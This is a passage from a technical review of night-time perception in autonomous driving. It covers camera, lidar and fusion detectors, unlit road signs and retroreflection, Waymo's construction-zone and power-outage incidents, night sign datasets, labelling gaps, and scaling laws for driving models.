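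However, the team split each drive at random into training and test images. At the speed and frame rate they used at night, successive frames were only about 0.7 metres apart, so many test images must be nearly identical to training images. The second network may have memorised where the parked cars stood rather than detecting them in the test images. A fairer test would use a stretch of road that was not in the training set. Without one, the score of 0.550 is weak evidence about what information the night pixels contained.

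### Three-dimensional detection

A driving system needs to know how far away an object is as well as where it appears in the image. PETR, a camera-only detector that estimates boxes in three dimensions, averaged 35.9 by day, 35.7 at dusk and 22.4 at night on the DrivIng route. Its score barely changed at dusk but fell by more than a third at night, so a test that groups dusk and night as "low light" would understate the loss at night.

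The same research group then recorded a motorway construction zone. Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026), in *WorkIng*, trained separate models for day and night and tested each in its own conditions, so the night models had learned from night data. They warn against comparing day and night scores directly, because the night test leaves out buses, motorcycles and pedestrians, which were too rare to score. It is safer to look at how each score changed as they added training data. Each cell below gives the mean average precision by day, then at night, on a scale from 0 to 1:

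| Detector | Construction-zone data only | Plus DrivIng data | Plus simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETR (cameras) | 0.37 / 0.33 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.41 / 0.44 |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.78 / 0.83 | 0.79 / 0.86 |
| BEVFusion (both) | 0.75 / 0.78 | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.83 / 0.88 |

Adding ordinary driving data raised PETR's night precision by 0.07 but did not change its daytime precision. This is probably because the night model had too few training examples. The night recordings contain only 29,387 labelled boxes, compared with 198,012 in the daytime recordings.

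The lidar detector's results support this explanation. Darkness should hardly affect lidar, but this detector also gained more at night (0.05) than by day (0.02). Part of the apparent night effect in such a dataset may therefore come from a small training set. A team comparing models trained separately on day and night data would need to use equal amounts of each before attributing a performance gap to darkness.

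As noted earlier, adding a camera can make a good lidar system worse at night. *UP-Fuse* (2026) reports a test of systems that label every point in a three-dimensional scene, trained on 630 daytime scenes from nuScenes and tested on 15 night scenes. Three methods that combine camera and lidar scored 2.1% to 3.1% lower than their own lidar-only versions. They had learned to rely on the camera in daylight and kept relying on it when its images were dark. The UP-Fuse method, which gives the camera less weight where it estimates the camera is unreliable, scored 0.1% higher than its lidar-only version.

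In the construction-zone study, training data had a large effect on how much the camera contributed. Xie and colleagues also use a score out of 100 that combines precision with errors in position, size and orientation. With construction-zone data alone, the lidar detector scored 81.6 at night, and the detector combining camera and lidar scored 77.7. With all the training data, they scored 87.6 and 87.7. Xie and colleagues say this is consistent with a camera stream that is "data-starved, not uninformative", but acknowledge that their experiment does not isolate the cause.

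By day, however, the same additions took the combined detector from 2.8 points behind the lidar detector to 4.2 points ahead. With the fullest training, the camera appears to have added about 4 points by day and almost nothing at night. This is a rough estimate, because the two detectors differ in design as well as in sensors. It suggests that the extra data stopped the camera from making detection worse at night but did not make it as useful as it is by day.

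### End-to-end driving

Xie and colleagues also tested two end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD, again training separate versions for day and night. They gave both planners lidar as well as camera data. Each planner proposed a path for the next two seconds, which the researchers compared with the path the human driver took. A proposed path counts as a collision if it crosses the box labelled around an obstacle.

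At night, the average distance between the proposed and actual paths rose from 0.74 to 0.90 metres for UniAD and from 0.62 to 0.94 metres for VAD. The average collision rate barely changed for UniAD (2.14% to 2.19%) but rose from 1.87% to 2.16% for VAD.

The averages combine opposite results at different time horizons. Half a second ahead, the collision rate rose from 0.11% by day to 0.85% at night for UniAD, and from 0.14% to 0.85% for VAD. Two seconds ahead, both planners had fewer collisions at night than by day. The two planners also had the same night rate as each other at half a second, and again at one second, which suggests that a few frames determined the results. The recordings cover one corridor, and the night test set comes from about a tenth of a 12.7-kilometre drive, which is too little to establish how much more dangerous end-to-end planning is at night.

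Adding simulated scenes to the training data reduced both planners' collision rates by day and at night. UniAD's rate fell to 1.17% by day and 1.65% at night, and VAD's fell to 1.09% by day and 1.78% at night. The gap between day and night grew because the daytime rates fell more. A narrower gap is therefore not always better, and the gap is hard to interpret without the night collision rate.

A planner's design can also matter a great deal. *World4Drive* (2025) reports 63.7% fewer night collisions on nuScenes than an earlier planner, LAW. With such a large difference in the same conditions, lost light cannot account for most of LAW's night collisions. According to the paper, earlier models of this kind learn by predicting how a scene will change over time, and uneven brightness at night disrupts that learning. If so, some of the drop in performance at night comes from the training method,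 and adding more night images might not remove it.

### Do large pretrained vision models help?

Large pretrained vision models learn general visual features from huge collections of images, and engineers then adapt them to a particular task. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vireo*, compare several of them on semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. All the models below trained on Cityscapes, a set of daytime street images, and none trained on the bad-weather or night images used to test them. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes, in percent:

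| Type of model | Example | Night | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | RobustNet | 24.3 | 64.3 | 49.8 |
| Transformer | CMFormer | 33.7 | 77.8 | 64.3 |
| Transformer | HGFormer | 52.7 | 69.9 | 68.6 |
| Built on a vision-language model | FC-CLIP | 40.8 | 64.4 | 61.5 |
| Built on a large vision model | REIN | 55.9 | 79.5 | 70.6 |
| Built on large vision and depth models | Vireo | 60.6 | 82.3 | 76.2 |

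Large vision models help at night. The three methods in the comparison that use them scored between 55.9 and 60.6, while the three convolutional methods scored between 12.7 and 24.3. Night was still the hardest condition for all of them. Vireo lost about 22 points between fog and night, compared with 40 for RobustNet.

Factors other than pretraining also help. HGFormer uses no large vision model, but it came within about 3 points of REIN at night, and its drop from fog to night was smaller than Vireo's. FC-CLIP and the three other methods designed to recognise objects from text descriptions scored between 27.7 and 40.8 at night, all below HGFormer. The test has only 406 images across four conditions, so a difference of 2 or 3 points between models may not mean much.

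Chen and colleagues did not retrain any of these models on night images, so their comparison cannot show how much of the remaining performance loss comes from missing night data. The advantage of large vision models may also come from training data, because they probably learned from many photographs taken after dark. How engineers adapt these models may matter too. Vireo leaves its pretrained networks unchanged and trains only the parts added around them, which should preserve what the networks learned in pretraining. Daytime fine-tuning, by contrast, seems to have damaged the detector that Wang and colleagues tested.

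Results from other tasks are less encouraging. *U-SEG* (2026) found that the large vision model DINOv2 did worse than a basic convolutional network on Cityscapes, despite many attempts to improve it. On a more varied dataset of everyday scenes, a small version of DINOv2 did much better than the convolutional network. The paper concludes that Cityscapes isn't varied enough to adapt such a model well, though it did not test night images separately.

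Extensively pretrained models also benefit from a second sensor at night. In *DepthVision*, adding lidar data to a second vision-language model, LLaVA-1.6, improved its accuracy on safety-critical objects at night by 15.5%. One method, which blended the lidar and camera images pixel by pixel, made performance worse by day, when the camera image was already clear.

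## Why are unlit road signs a hard case?

A driving system has to read a road sign as well as find it, whereas it only has to find a pedestrian. Most signs have no lamp and look bright at night only because their surface reflects a car's headlights back towards it. A sign is unlit when no lamp or street light reaches it, so its only light comes from the headlamps of passing cars.

### How a sign becomes visible at night

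Some large signs, particularly overhead ones, have their own lamps, which light the face from the front or from behind. In towns, street lighting often reaches the sign. Elsewhere, drivers and cameras rely on retroreflection from a thin sheet on the sign's face that contains glass beads or tiny prisms. One common prism has three reflecting faces at right angles, like the corner of a room. A headlamp ray travelling in direction (x, y, z) bounces off all three faces, and each bounce reverses one component, so the ray leaves in direction (−x, −y, −z), straight back towards the headlamp.

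The brightness of the sign, or its luminance L, is roughly:

L = R × I / d²

Here I is the intensity of the headlamps in the direction of the sign, d is the distance, and R is the coefficient of retroreflection, which measures how strongly the sheet returns light. Suppose two headlamps together send 400 candela towards a sign 100 metres away, and R is 250 candela per lux per square metre. L is then 10 candela per square metre. (This and the later worked examples are illustrative.) Matt white paint in the same place would reach about 0.01, so the sheet makes the sign about a thousand times brighter.

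The sign returns light in a narrow cone around the headlamp and looks bright only from inside that cone. Production cars read signs with a camera on the windscreen, usually near the rear-view mirror (Menon, 2026, *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*). If the camera is 0.6 metres above the headlamps, the angle between lamp and camera, measured at the sign, is 0.3° at 100 metres and 1.1° at 30 metres. Some common sheeting loses more than half its brightness as this angle grows from 0.2° to 0.5°. A roof camera is further from the headlamps, so it will usually record a dimmer image of the same sign.

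### How signs go dark

A sign that relies on its own lamp can go dark suddenly. If its face is also retroreflective, headlamps still make it visible, though it may be much dimmer than usual. An unlit light box with a plain plastic face is a dark rectangle against a dark sky.

Sheeting fails gradually. If wear reduces R from 250 to 50, the sign in the example drops from 10 candela per square metre to 2. Dirt dims a sign more than its appearance suggests, because the light passes through it twice. A sign under a film that lets through 60% of the light returns only 36% of what a clean sign would. Worn sheeting can look normal by day, when ordinary reflection makes the print visible. Daytime photographs therefore don't show which signs will be dark at night, so software that converts them into night images can't darken the right ones.

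Overhead signs are difficult even when they are new. A sign 6 metres above the road is about 3° above the headlamps at 100 metres and 6° at 50 metres. Low beams send most of their light below the horizontal, so the sign receives only the weak light above the brightest part of the beam. Halving the distance would normally quadruple the light on an object, but as the car approaches an overhead sign, the sign moves further outside the beam. The camera also moves closer to the edge of the cone of light that the sign reflects back. Signs beyond a bend have similar problems because they are off to the side of the beam, as do signs on the side of oncoming traffic, where low beams are aimed lower to avoid dazzling other drivers.

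Too much light can also make a sign unreadable. Glare from oncoming headlamps reduces contrast across the image, and the sign itself may be overexposed. Suppose a camera sets its exposure for a dark road, so that a surface of 0.1 candela per square metre yields 100 photoelectrons per pixel. If each pixel holds at most 10,000, anything brighter than 10 candela per square metre comes out white. On a nearby green sign, white letters at 60 and a background at 12 both exceed that limit, so the text disappears. An exposure a tenth as long would yield 6,000 and 1,200 photoelectrons and preserve the text.

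More night images in training might help a model recognise a dim or unevenly lit sign, but they won't let it read text in an overexposed patch or on a panel that reflected almost no light to the camera.

### Finding the panel and reading it

Lidar can detect a sign that the headlamps miss, because retroreflective sheeting returns laser pulses strongly. But with an angular resolution of 0.1°, it puts only eight or nine points across a 75-centimetre sign 50 metres away. That may be enough to recognise an octagon, and so a stop sign, but not to read a speed limit. Radar may get an echo from the metal panel but can't read the sign, and thermal cameras barely record the print, so most cars depend on the ordinary camera to read signs.

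Even a well-lit sign covers few pixels in that camera's image. A sign may take up only about 30 by 30 pixels of a 2048 by 2048 image, according to *YOLO-LLTS* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025). They ran their detector on images of 640 by 640 pixels, and shrinking the picture to that size would leave such a sign about 9 pixels wide. The camera also has little time to read the sign. If it can read the sign only from 60 metres away and loses it from view at 20, a car travelling at 30 m/s gives it about 1.3 seconds.

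A detailed map removes much of this difficulty for permanent signs. The operator records each sign's position and meaning in advance, often by day, so the car can look up the speed limit instead of reading it. The camera only needs to confirm what the map contains. This fails when a sign is newer than the map, as temporary signs nearly always are. A map can also make matters worse. If it shows an open ramp and the camera misses the "ramp closed" sign, the car has no information that conflicts with driving up the ramp.

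### Waymo and the closed ramps

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported one incident on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which its cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" in Phoenix and entered freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. It said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

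Five incidents in one city on one day suggest a shared cause, since the cars ran the same driving system. The Phoenix closures were also planned, so information about them existed before any car reached the ramp. Part of Waymo's remedy is to identify construction zones in advance, which doesn't depend on a camera reading anything. The new software is also meant to recognise these zones better, and it slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one.

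The filing doesn't give the time of day or the lighting for the Phoenix incidents, so they are evidence about temporary signs, but darkness may not have been a factor. One Bay Area incident that May happened at night. According to SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026), a passenger posted that his car had sped through a closed stretch of freeway "tonight". But in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the same passenger recalled construction signs and lights, so this doesn't appear to be a case of an unlit sign.

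Incidents continued after the remedy. Waymo reopened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix on 29 July (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). On 5 November, three of its cars entered a construction zone on a California freeway, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026). Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways.

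### Traffic lights without power

An unlit traffic light, unlike an unlit sign, means that drivers must treat the junction as a four-way stop. To follow that rule, a car first has to establish that the traffic light is there. Its camera can pick up the housing by day, but at night the housing may be black against a black sky, and the map may be the only evidence of it.

Even then, a camera that records no lit lamp leaves the car with an ambiguity. The power may have failed, a lorry may be blocking the view, or short exposures may have missed a flickering LED. Suppose one traffic light in 10,000 is dark at any time, and the camera misses a working one once in 1,000 approaches. When the camera finds no lit lamp, the probability that the light is really dark is only:

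0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%

If the car has information that a third of the lights in the area have lost power, the same observation makes it 99.8% likely that the light is dark.

San Francisco had a power cut on that scale on 20 December 2025. Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), says the cut affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes asks for confirmation first, and so many cars did so at once that a backlog of requests built up. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross more decisively, a change supported by the arithmetic above.

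These delays also happened during the day. Fortune (2025) reported that cars were already stopping in the street or pulling over on Saturday afternoon. In a separate report, Fortune (2025) explained that self-driving cars generally stop when they are unsure. Stopping may be cautious for one car, but it blocks junctions when many cars do it together.

### Training on night signs in India

These incidents don't show how much night training data matters for signs, but Mishra and Lone (2025) tested this directly in *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* and found a very large effect. Their Indian Nighttime Traffic Sign Dataset (INTSD) contains 11,016 images, which they took in six districts with a cheap action camera and several smartphones. About 10,000 are night images, and 6,004 of those contain signs. Annotators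 labelled 14,044 signs in 41 classes, including four for things that models often confuse with ordinary signs, such as advertisements and damaged signs.

For the main comparison, Mishra and Lone used the eight classes that INTSD shares with an earlier Indian dataset of daytime signs. They tested two detectors: YOLO-TS, which other researchers had designed for traffic signs, and their own LENS-Net, which adjusts the brightness and sharpness of each image before detection. They trained each detector on daytime data, on daytime data plus an equal amount of night data, and on night data alone, then tested all three versions on night images. In a separate test, they cropped the signs from the images so that models only had to classify them.

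| Model and task | Day only | Day plus night | Night only |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-TS, finding signs (mAP@50) | 5.3% | 91.8% | 92.1% |
| LENS-Net, finding signs (mAP@50) | 5.9% | 94.3% | 93.8% |
| YOLO-TS, naming cropped signs (accuracy) | 71.8% | 93.9% | 96.9% |
| LENS-Net, naming cropped signs (accuracy) | 83.7% | 89.0% | 93.0% |

Trained only on daytime images, both detectors found almost nothing. Adding night images raised their scores by more than 86 points. Adding them also doubled the training set, but the extra images alone can't plausibly explain such a large increase, and training only on night images worked about as well.

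When given cropped images of the signs, the daytime models, including a third model that only classifies signs, still identified 72% to 84% correctly. Their average recall across the eight classes was 58% to 76%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The signs must still have looked fairly similar to those in the daytime training images, so the main difficulty was finding them in the whole image.

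Darkness may not be the only reason YOLO-TS did so badly at night. The day and night images came from different collections, which probably differ in their cameras, in how large the signs appear, and in how tightly annotators drew the boxes. In Xu's experiment, where day and night images came from one collection, a detector with no night training reached 70% of the best score at night, compared with 6% for YOLO-TS here. Mishra and Lone took 1,012 daytime images on the same routes as their night ones. If a daytime-trained detector did well on those and badly at night, darkness would be the likely cause, but the main results don't include this test.

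The scores after night training may also be too high because, as in *DarkDriving*, the training and test images may show the same objects. The team kept one video frame per second, so a car approaching a sign at 36 km/h may record it several times, once every 10 metres. They divided the images into five parts with a similar mix of classes in each, but describe no rule for keeping images of the same sign in the same part.

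For unlit signs, the choice of images matters more than either of these problems. The team discarded frames in which severe glare or motion blur left no sign visible. Annotators then drew the boxes from the night images, so a sign too dark for them to see would have no box, and a detector would not be penalized for missing it. Some of the 4,000 night images without labelled signs could contain such a sign.

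The 92% therefore applies to signs that a person can make out in the image. The detectors found those signs once they had trained on night images, which is strong evidence that they had missed them for lack of training data. We can't tell from the experiment how often a sign is too dark for anyone to find.

Rare signs remained difficult even after night training. Overall accuracy can hide this because the five most common classes make up three-quarters of the labels. Across all 41 classes, a detector called YOLOv10-L named 70% of signs correctly, but its average recall per class was only 27%. YOLO-TS did better, at 90% and 74%.

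### Night signs in Chinese cities

Lin and colleagues built a dataset that largely avoids the problem of repeated signs. Their Chinese Nighttime Traffic Sign Sample Set (CNTSSS) contains 4,062 images from 17 cities, taken between dusk and late night. They trained their detector, YOLO-LLTS, on images from 13 cities and tested it on images from the other four. It reached an mAP@50 of 81.2% and found 74.9% of the signs, although it only had to sort them into three broad classes: prohibitions, instructions and warnings.

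Mishra and Lone also tested LENS-Net on CNTSSS, where it scored 69.2%, compared with 94.5% on the full INTSD. Repeated signs in INTSD may explain part of the difference, but the two datasets also differ in cameras, sign designs and sign sizes.

The detector's design clearly affected the score. Lin and colleagues started from a standard detector that scored 75.1% on CNTSSS, then added finer feature grids for small signs, a module that combines features from differently sized areas of the image, and another that sharpens edges and raises contrast. Together these changes raised the score by 6.1 points with the same training images, so the standard detector had failed to use some of the information in the pixels.

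Results on another Chinese dataset, CCTSDB2021, also suggest that the 5.3% in India is an extreme case. Most of the CCTSDB2021 training images were taken in daytime and a small share at night. On 500 night test images, YOLO-LLTS scored 87.8%, and YOLOv5-L, a general-purpose detector from 2020, scored 78.6%. But because the training set included some night images, these results don't show how well a detector trained without any would have done.

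Lin and colleagues also tested YOLO-LLTS on TT100K-night, a set of night images generated from daytime photographs, and it scored 71.4%. These images provide little evidence about unlit signs, because the original photographs were taken in daylight and don't show how a sign's sheeting responds to headlamps.

The closest evidence on unlit signs comes from YOLO-LLTS's failures. Lin and colleagues report that it missed signs and raised false alarms where the lighting was weak or the road had no street lamps. They show example images but give no separate score for those roads.

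## Why do rare night conditions stay rare in large datasets?

Roads with weak lighting or no street lamps, where YOLO-LLTS did worst, make up a small part of most driving datasets. A dataset can be 20% night driving and still contain almost no images of a particular unlit sign.

### From a million frames to two encounters

Suppose a dataset contains a million frames. Of these, 20% show night driving, 5% of the night frames show unlit roads, and 1% of those show one particular type of unlit sign:

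1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 100 frames

If the camera takes 10 frames a second and the sign stays in view for five seconds, each encounter produces 50 frames. The 100 frames therefore come from two encounters, possibly with the same sign. If one encounter goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the model is trained on a single encounter and tested on a single encounter. Two is also only the expected number, and if encounters happen independently, about one in seven datasets of this size would contain none.

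A dataset of the same size captures more rare encounters if its frames are spread over more driving. If the team keeps only one frame in 50, a million frames contain about 100 encounters instead of two. BDD100K also spreads its frames out, taking each labelled image from a different video.

The calculation is exact because each percentage applies to the frames left by the previous step. Developers often know only the overall shares, such as 20% night, 5% unlit roads and 1% this type of sign. Multiplying those assumes that the conditions are independent, for example that unlit roads are as common in the night footage as in the daytime footage. If drivers mostly kept to lit streets after dark, and only 0.5% of night frames showed unlit roads, the 100 frames would fall to 10. If instead unlit roads made up 5% of night frames, but the sign mainly stood on unlit roads and appeared in 5% of those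 frames, there would be 500.

Estimates that assume conditions occur independently can be far off. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) counted the images in the BDD100K dataset by condition. Of its 69,863 training images, 40% show night and 12% show residential streets. If these were independent, about 3,230 images would show residential streets at night, but only 1,813 do. Only 67 images show fog at night, although that is slightly more than the 52 that independence would predict.

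Night images contain fewer people on average than daytime images. Across city streets, highways and residential streets, night accounts for 43% of the day and night training images but only 22% of the labelled people. The 1,813 residential night images contain 327 people, of whom 34 are riding something. The matching test images contain only 55 people, so Becker and colleagues, who required at least 500, left these images out of their main averages.

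### What kind of night do public datasets contain?

*Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) lists the scenes in the Waymo Open Dataset by time of day. All the recordings in KITTI, an older and widely used dataset, come from sunny days in one German city, according to the survey *Deep Multi-modal Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2019). The table combines this information with the BDD100K counts and the details of datasets discussed earlier.

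| Dataset | Day | Night | Dawn or dusk | Kind of night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 0% | 0% | None |
| Waymo Open Dataset (training) | 81% | 10% | 9% | Cities and suburbs in California and Arizona |
| nuScenes | not listed | about 12% | not listed | City streets |
| EuroCity Persons | not listed | at least 8% | not listed | Streets in European cities |
| BDD100K (training) | 53% | 40% | 7% | 67% city streets, 25% highways, 6% residential |
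| DarkDriving | 50% | 50% | 0% | Closed test field, with and without street lamps |
| Provident Vehicle Detection at Night | 0% | 100% | 0% | Rural roads |

Two of these shares are estimates. The nuScenes figure is the 4,600 night images that Wang and colleagues list divided by the roughly 40,000 annotated frames in the whole dataset, which assumes one image per frame. The EuroCity Persons figure is a minimum because it counts only the night images in the training set.

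*nuScenes* (2019) presents its collection as the first to combine several types of sensor with night and rain. Even so, such datasets contain little night driving. The Waymo training set has 79 night scenes of 20 seconds each, or about 26 minutes.

Most of that driving also takes place under artificial light. *Nighttime Autonomous Driving Scene Reconstruction with Physically-Based Gaussian Splatting* (2026) uses 11 low-light scenes from each of nuScenes and the Waymo dataset, chosen for a dark sky and sharp local light from sources such as headlights, buildings and street lamps. Even scenes chosen for their darkness are therefore a poor guide to an unlit country road. The two datasets in the table with more suitable roads have limited labels. DarkDriving labels only cars, and Provident Vehicle Detection at Night labels oncoming vehicles and their light.

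BDD100K has tags for each image's weather, type of scene and time of day, but none for whether the road has street lamps. A developer with similar tags has to go back to the images to count how many show unlit roads.

Company datasets are much larger. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) used up to 8,192 hours of driving from NVIDIA's internal collection, which covers more than 10 countries, in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. About 9% of the driving was at night and 4% was on rural roads. If night and rural driving were independent, rural night driving would make up 0.36% of the total, or about 30 hours. If it were as under-represented as residential night driving is in BDD100K, there would be only about 17 hours.

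### Objects that nobody labels

Annotators can label only the pedestrians they can see, as with the signs in INTSD, the Indian dataset. Training treats an unlabelled pedestrian as background and penalises the model for detecting that person. A faint outline may therefore lower the model's detection score when it should raise it.

The same missing labels distort the test. Suppose 100 pedestrians are present in a set of night images, and annotators label 80 of them. Two detectors then produce these results:

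| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled people found | 72 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Unlabelled people found | 2 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Reported recall | 90% | 90% |
| True recall | 74% | 84% |
| Real people counted as false alarms | 2 | 12 |

Detector B is better at finding people in the dark but gets a worse overall score, because the test counts more of its correct detections as false alarms. A developer choosing by that score would pick the detector that is worse at finding people in the dark.

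The BDD100K labels contain indirect evidence that this happens. Becker and colleagues report how many labelled boxes are less than 32 pixels tall after they halve the image size, which mostly means distant people and vehicles. The shares in their training images are:

| Scene | People, day | People, night | Vehicles, day | Vehicles, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City street | 63% | 57% | 70% | 70% |
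| Highway | 73% | 63% | 82% | 80% |
| Residential | 63% | 45% | 72% | 63% |

At night, small bounding boxes become less common for people in all three settings, but stay about as common as by day for vehicles on city streets and highways. Annotators would produce this pattern if they overlooked distant pedestrians in the dark but could still find distant cars by their lights. Small boxes also become less common for vehicles on residential streets, perhaps because parked cars have their lights off. But people may also be in different places at night, so the counts alone don't prove that labels are missing.

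Even visible things can be hard to label consistently at night. When Saralajew and colleagues asked several experts to draw boxes around the same lights, the boxes overlapped by a median of 52% for lights in direct view and 59% for reflections. Boxes usually need to overlap by 50% to count as a match, so many of the experts' boxes would barely match each other. In an earlier version of the project, annotators labelled only the strongest light from each vehicle, and the detector appeared to raise many false alarms. Saralajew and colleagues suspect that many of these were correct detections of weaker reflections.

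Reflections are hard to label consistently with boxes because they have no clear edge, so one group of researchers used single points instead. That difficulty is unusual, but inconsistent labels are common. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 78 datasets and found that inconsistent or insufficient labels were a recurring limitation, along with uneven coverage.

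### Labelling with a daytime image or lidar

Annotators can use a daytime photograph of the same place to identify objects they can't make out in the night image. This works for signs, poles and barriers, but not for a pedestrian who wasn't there during the day.

Copying a box from one image to the other works only if the two images line up closely. If the camera is a metre further to the side on its second trip, a 75-centimetre sign shifts by more than its own width, and the copied box misses it entirely. With an error of 5 centimetres, the boxes still overlap by about 88%, although any difference in the car's heading reduces this. Dark Zurich, an earlier set of paired driving images, is aligned only to within metres.

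To build DarkDriving, Wang and colleagues had an automated car follow the same path by day and at night. They located the car by matching its lidar data to a detailed map, then paired day and night images taken from positions no more than 5 centimetres apart. This produced 13,811 pairs from more than 60,000 images. Four people removed pairs with larger alignment errors or with objects that had moved, leaving 9,538. The work took eight days even on a closed field, so it would be hard to repeat on public roads.

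In the Waymo dataset, lidar and cameras record moving objects at nearly the same moment, usually within 7 milliseconds of each other. Annotators labelled everything within 75 metres using lidar and separately labelled whatever they could see in the camera images. Sun and colleagues provide software that projects the lidar boxes onto the images. With it, a team could count pedestrians at night who have a lidar box but no camera box, after removing those hidden from the camera by another object.

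This method is particularly useful for signs, because the dataset has 3.2 million lidar boxes for signs and none in the camera images. However, the labels reach only 75 metres, and a car in the earlier example needs 90 metres to stop from 30 m/s, so they don't cover the full stopping distance on a fast road.

These extra labels are safer for testing than for training. In a test, they reveal objects that the camera-based model missed. In training, a box around pixels that contain no trace of an object may teach the model to predict objects from their surroundings, such as a sign wherever there is a pole. One solution is to mark the area as an "ignore region" during training, so that a detection there is neither rewarded nor penalised.

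### How average loss treats rare cases

Training usually minimises the average loss, a number that measures the model's error over all the training examples. If group g makes up a share p of the data and has an average loss L, the overall loss is:

overall loss = Σ p(g) × L(g)

The 100 frames of the unlit sign make up 0.01% of the dataset. Suppose their average loss is 5, while the average loss on all the other frames is 0.5. Learning the sign perfectly would reduce the overall loss by 0.0005. Reducing the loss on all the other frames by 0.1% would do about the same.

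A large network may have enough capacity to do both. But with only two encounters, it can reduce the loss on those 100 frames by memorising them, which won't help with the next sign. Giving the frames more weight adds no new examples, so it may only speed up the memorising.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for models that face new conditions, describes a model trained to identify which kinds of object an image contains. It was trained to minimize its average loss on 64,993 BDD100K images, about half of them taken outside daytime. The model scored slightly higher on images from night, dawn and dusk alone than on a mixture of all hours. Earlier studies of detection and segmentation had found worse results outside daytime. The difference may arise because listing the objects in an image is easier than locating them.

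The result fits the formula, because a group that makes up half the data strongly affects the average. But it doesn't cover rare conditions within the night, such as unlit roads, where average loss is more likely to be a problem.

### Learning the lamps instead of the car

A model can also score well by learning a feature that usually accompanies an object. Almost every moving car at night has its lamps on. If 9,990 of the 10,000 cars in the night training images are lit, a detector that responds only to lamps can find 99.9% of the cars. It has only ten examples of unlit cars in the dark to learn from.

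Lamps are also the easiest thing to detect. *Provident Vehicle Detection at Night for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2021) explains that headlamps produce very bright peaks with sharp edges, which suits detectors that draw boxes around objects. According to *Patterns of Vehicle Lights* (2023), a car's body may not be visible to the camera in low light, but the spacing and size of its lamps can help estimate its position. So it is sensible for a detector to rely partly on lamps, because they may be the only visible sign of the car.

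Engineers originally built this reliance on lamps in by hand. *Optimized Loss Functions for Object detection* (2020) describes early systems that searched for lamps and paired them by shape and distance. Street lamps and traffic lights often caused errors. Neural networks that also used other features of the vehicle performed better than methods based on lamps alone, so at least some night images contain useful information about the rest of the car.

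That comparison doesn't show whether the newer networks can find a car with no lights. A direct test would photograph the same cars in the same places with their lamps on and then off. DarkDriving comes close, because Wang and colleagues used 12 combinations of street lighting and vehicle lamps. But the detection scores quoted earlier combine lit and unlit cars, and separate scores would help answer the question. Without such a test, reliance on lamps is a plausible explanation for missing an unlit car, but how much harm it causes is unknown.

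### How much does more driving data help?

Several recent studies have measured how errors fall as a dataset grows. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained planners on up to 4 million recorded examples of human driving, or more than 30,000 hours. The average distance between the planned path and the human's path followed a power law:

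error ∝ X^(−0.188)

Doubling the number of examples reduces the error by about 12%, and halving the error takes about 40 times as many examples.

Naumann and colleagues found smaller gains at the largest dataset sizes they tested. Going from 4,096 to 8,192 hours of data reduced the error in the car's predicted position three seconds ahead by 2.6%, from 0.936 to 0.912 metres. They estimate that a further 1% improvement would need about 4,000 more hours, 3% would need 29,000, and 5% would need 273,000. These estimates are probably too low, since an earlier version of their formula predicted 4,793 hours for a result that took 8,192.

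Part of the slowdown came from the model's size. A larger network reached the smaller one's best score with about 3,000 hours of data, 63% less than the smaller one needed. The mix of conditions stayed the same at every dataset size, but Naumann and colleagues give no separate result for night.

The results are less consistent in simulations where the car's decisions affect the situations it faces next. In two motorway scenarios, the average distance before the car left the road levelled off at around a kilometre after 256 hours of training data. Zheng and colleagues also found that safety scores improved quickly at first and then more slowly. By contrast, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of Waymo driving and found that simulated driving kept improving as they increased model size, data and computing power together.

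The Waymo model receives the positions of road users and the state of traffic lights from a perception system, not camera images. Training it on more data can therefore help it predict how a pedestrian is likely to move, but not detect one in the dark.

*BDD100K* (2018) provides some evidence on perception. The score it reports for finding the drivable part of the road rose from 64.2 with 10,000 training images to 71.1 with 20,000, but only to 71.4 with 70,000. These scores are averages over all conditions, so a rare condition could still be improving, or failing, without much effect on them. A developer who looked only at the average could conclude that more images were no longer worthwhile.

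The training method can also affect how much a model gains from more data. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) points out that earlier studies trained models to predict only the driver's actions, which provide little information per scene. It argues that models gain more from extra data when they also learn to predict how the scene will develop.

### Adding the right data

Zheng and colleagues also tested what happens when rare situations become more common but the dataset stays the same size. They chose two types of lane change and merging on which their planner did badly, and increased the number of examples within a fixed total of about 2 million:

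| Situation | Number of examples | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
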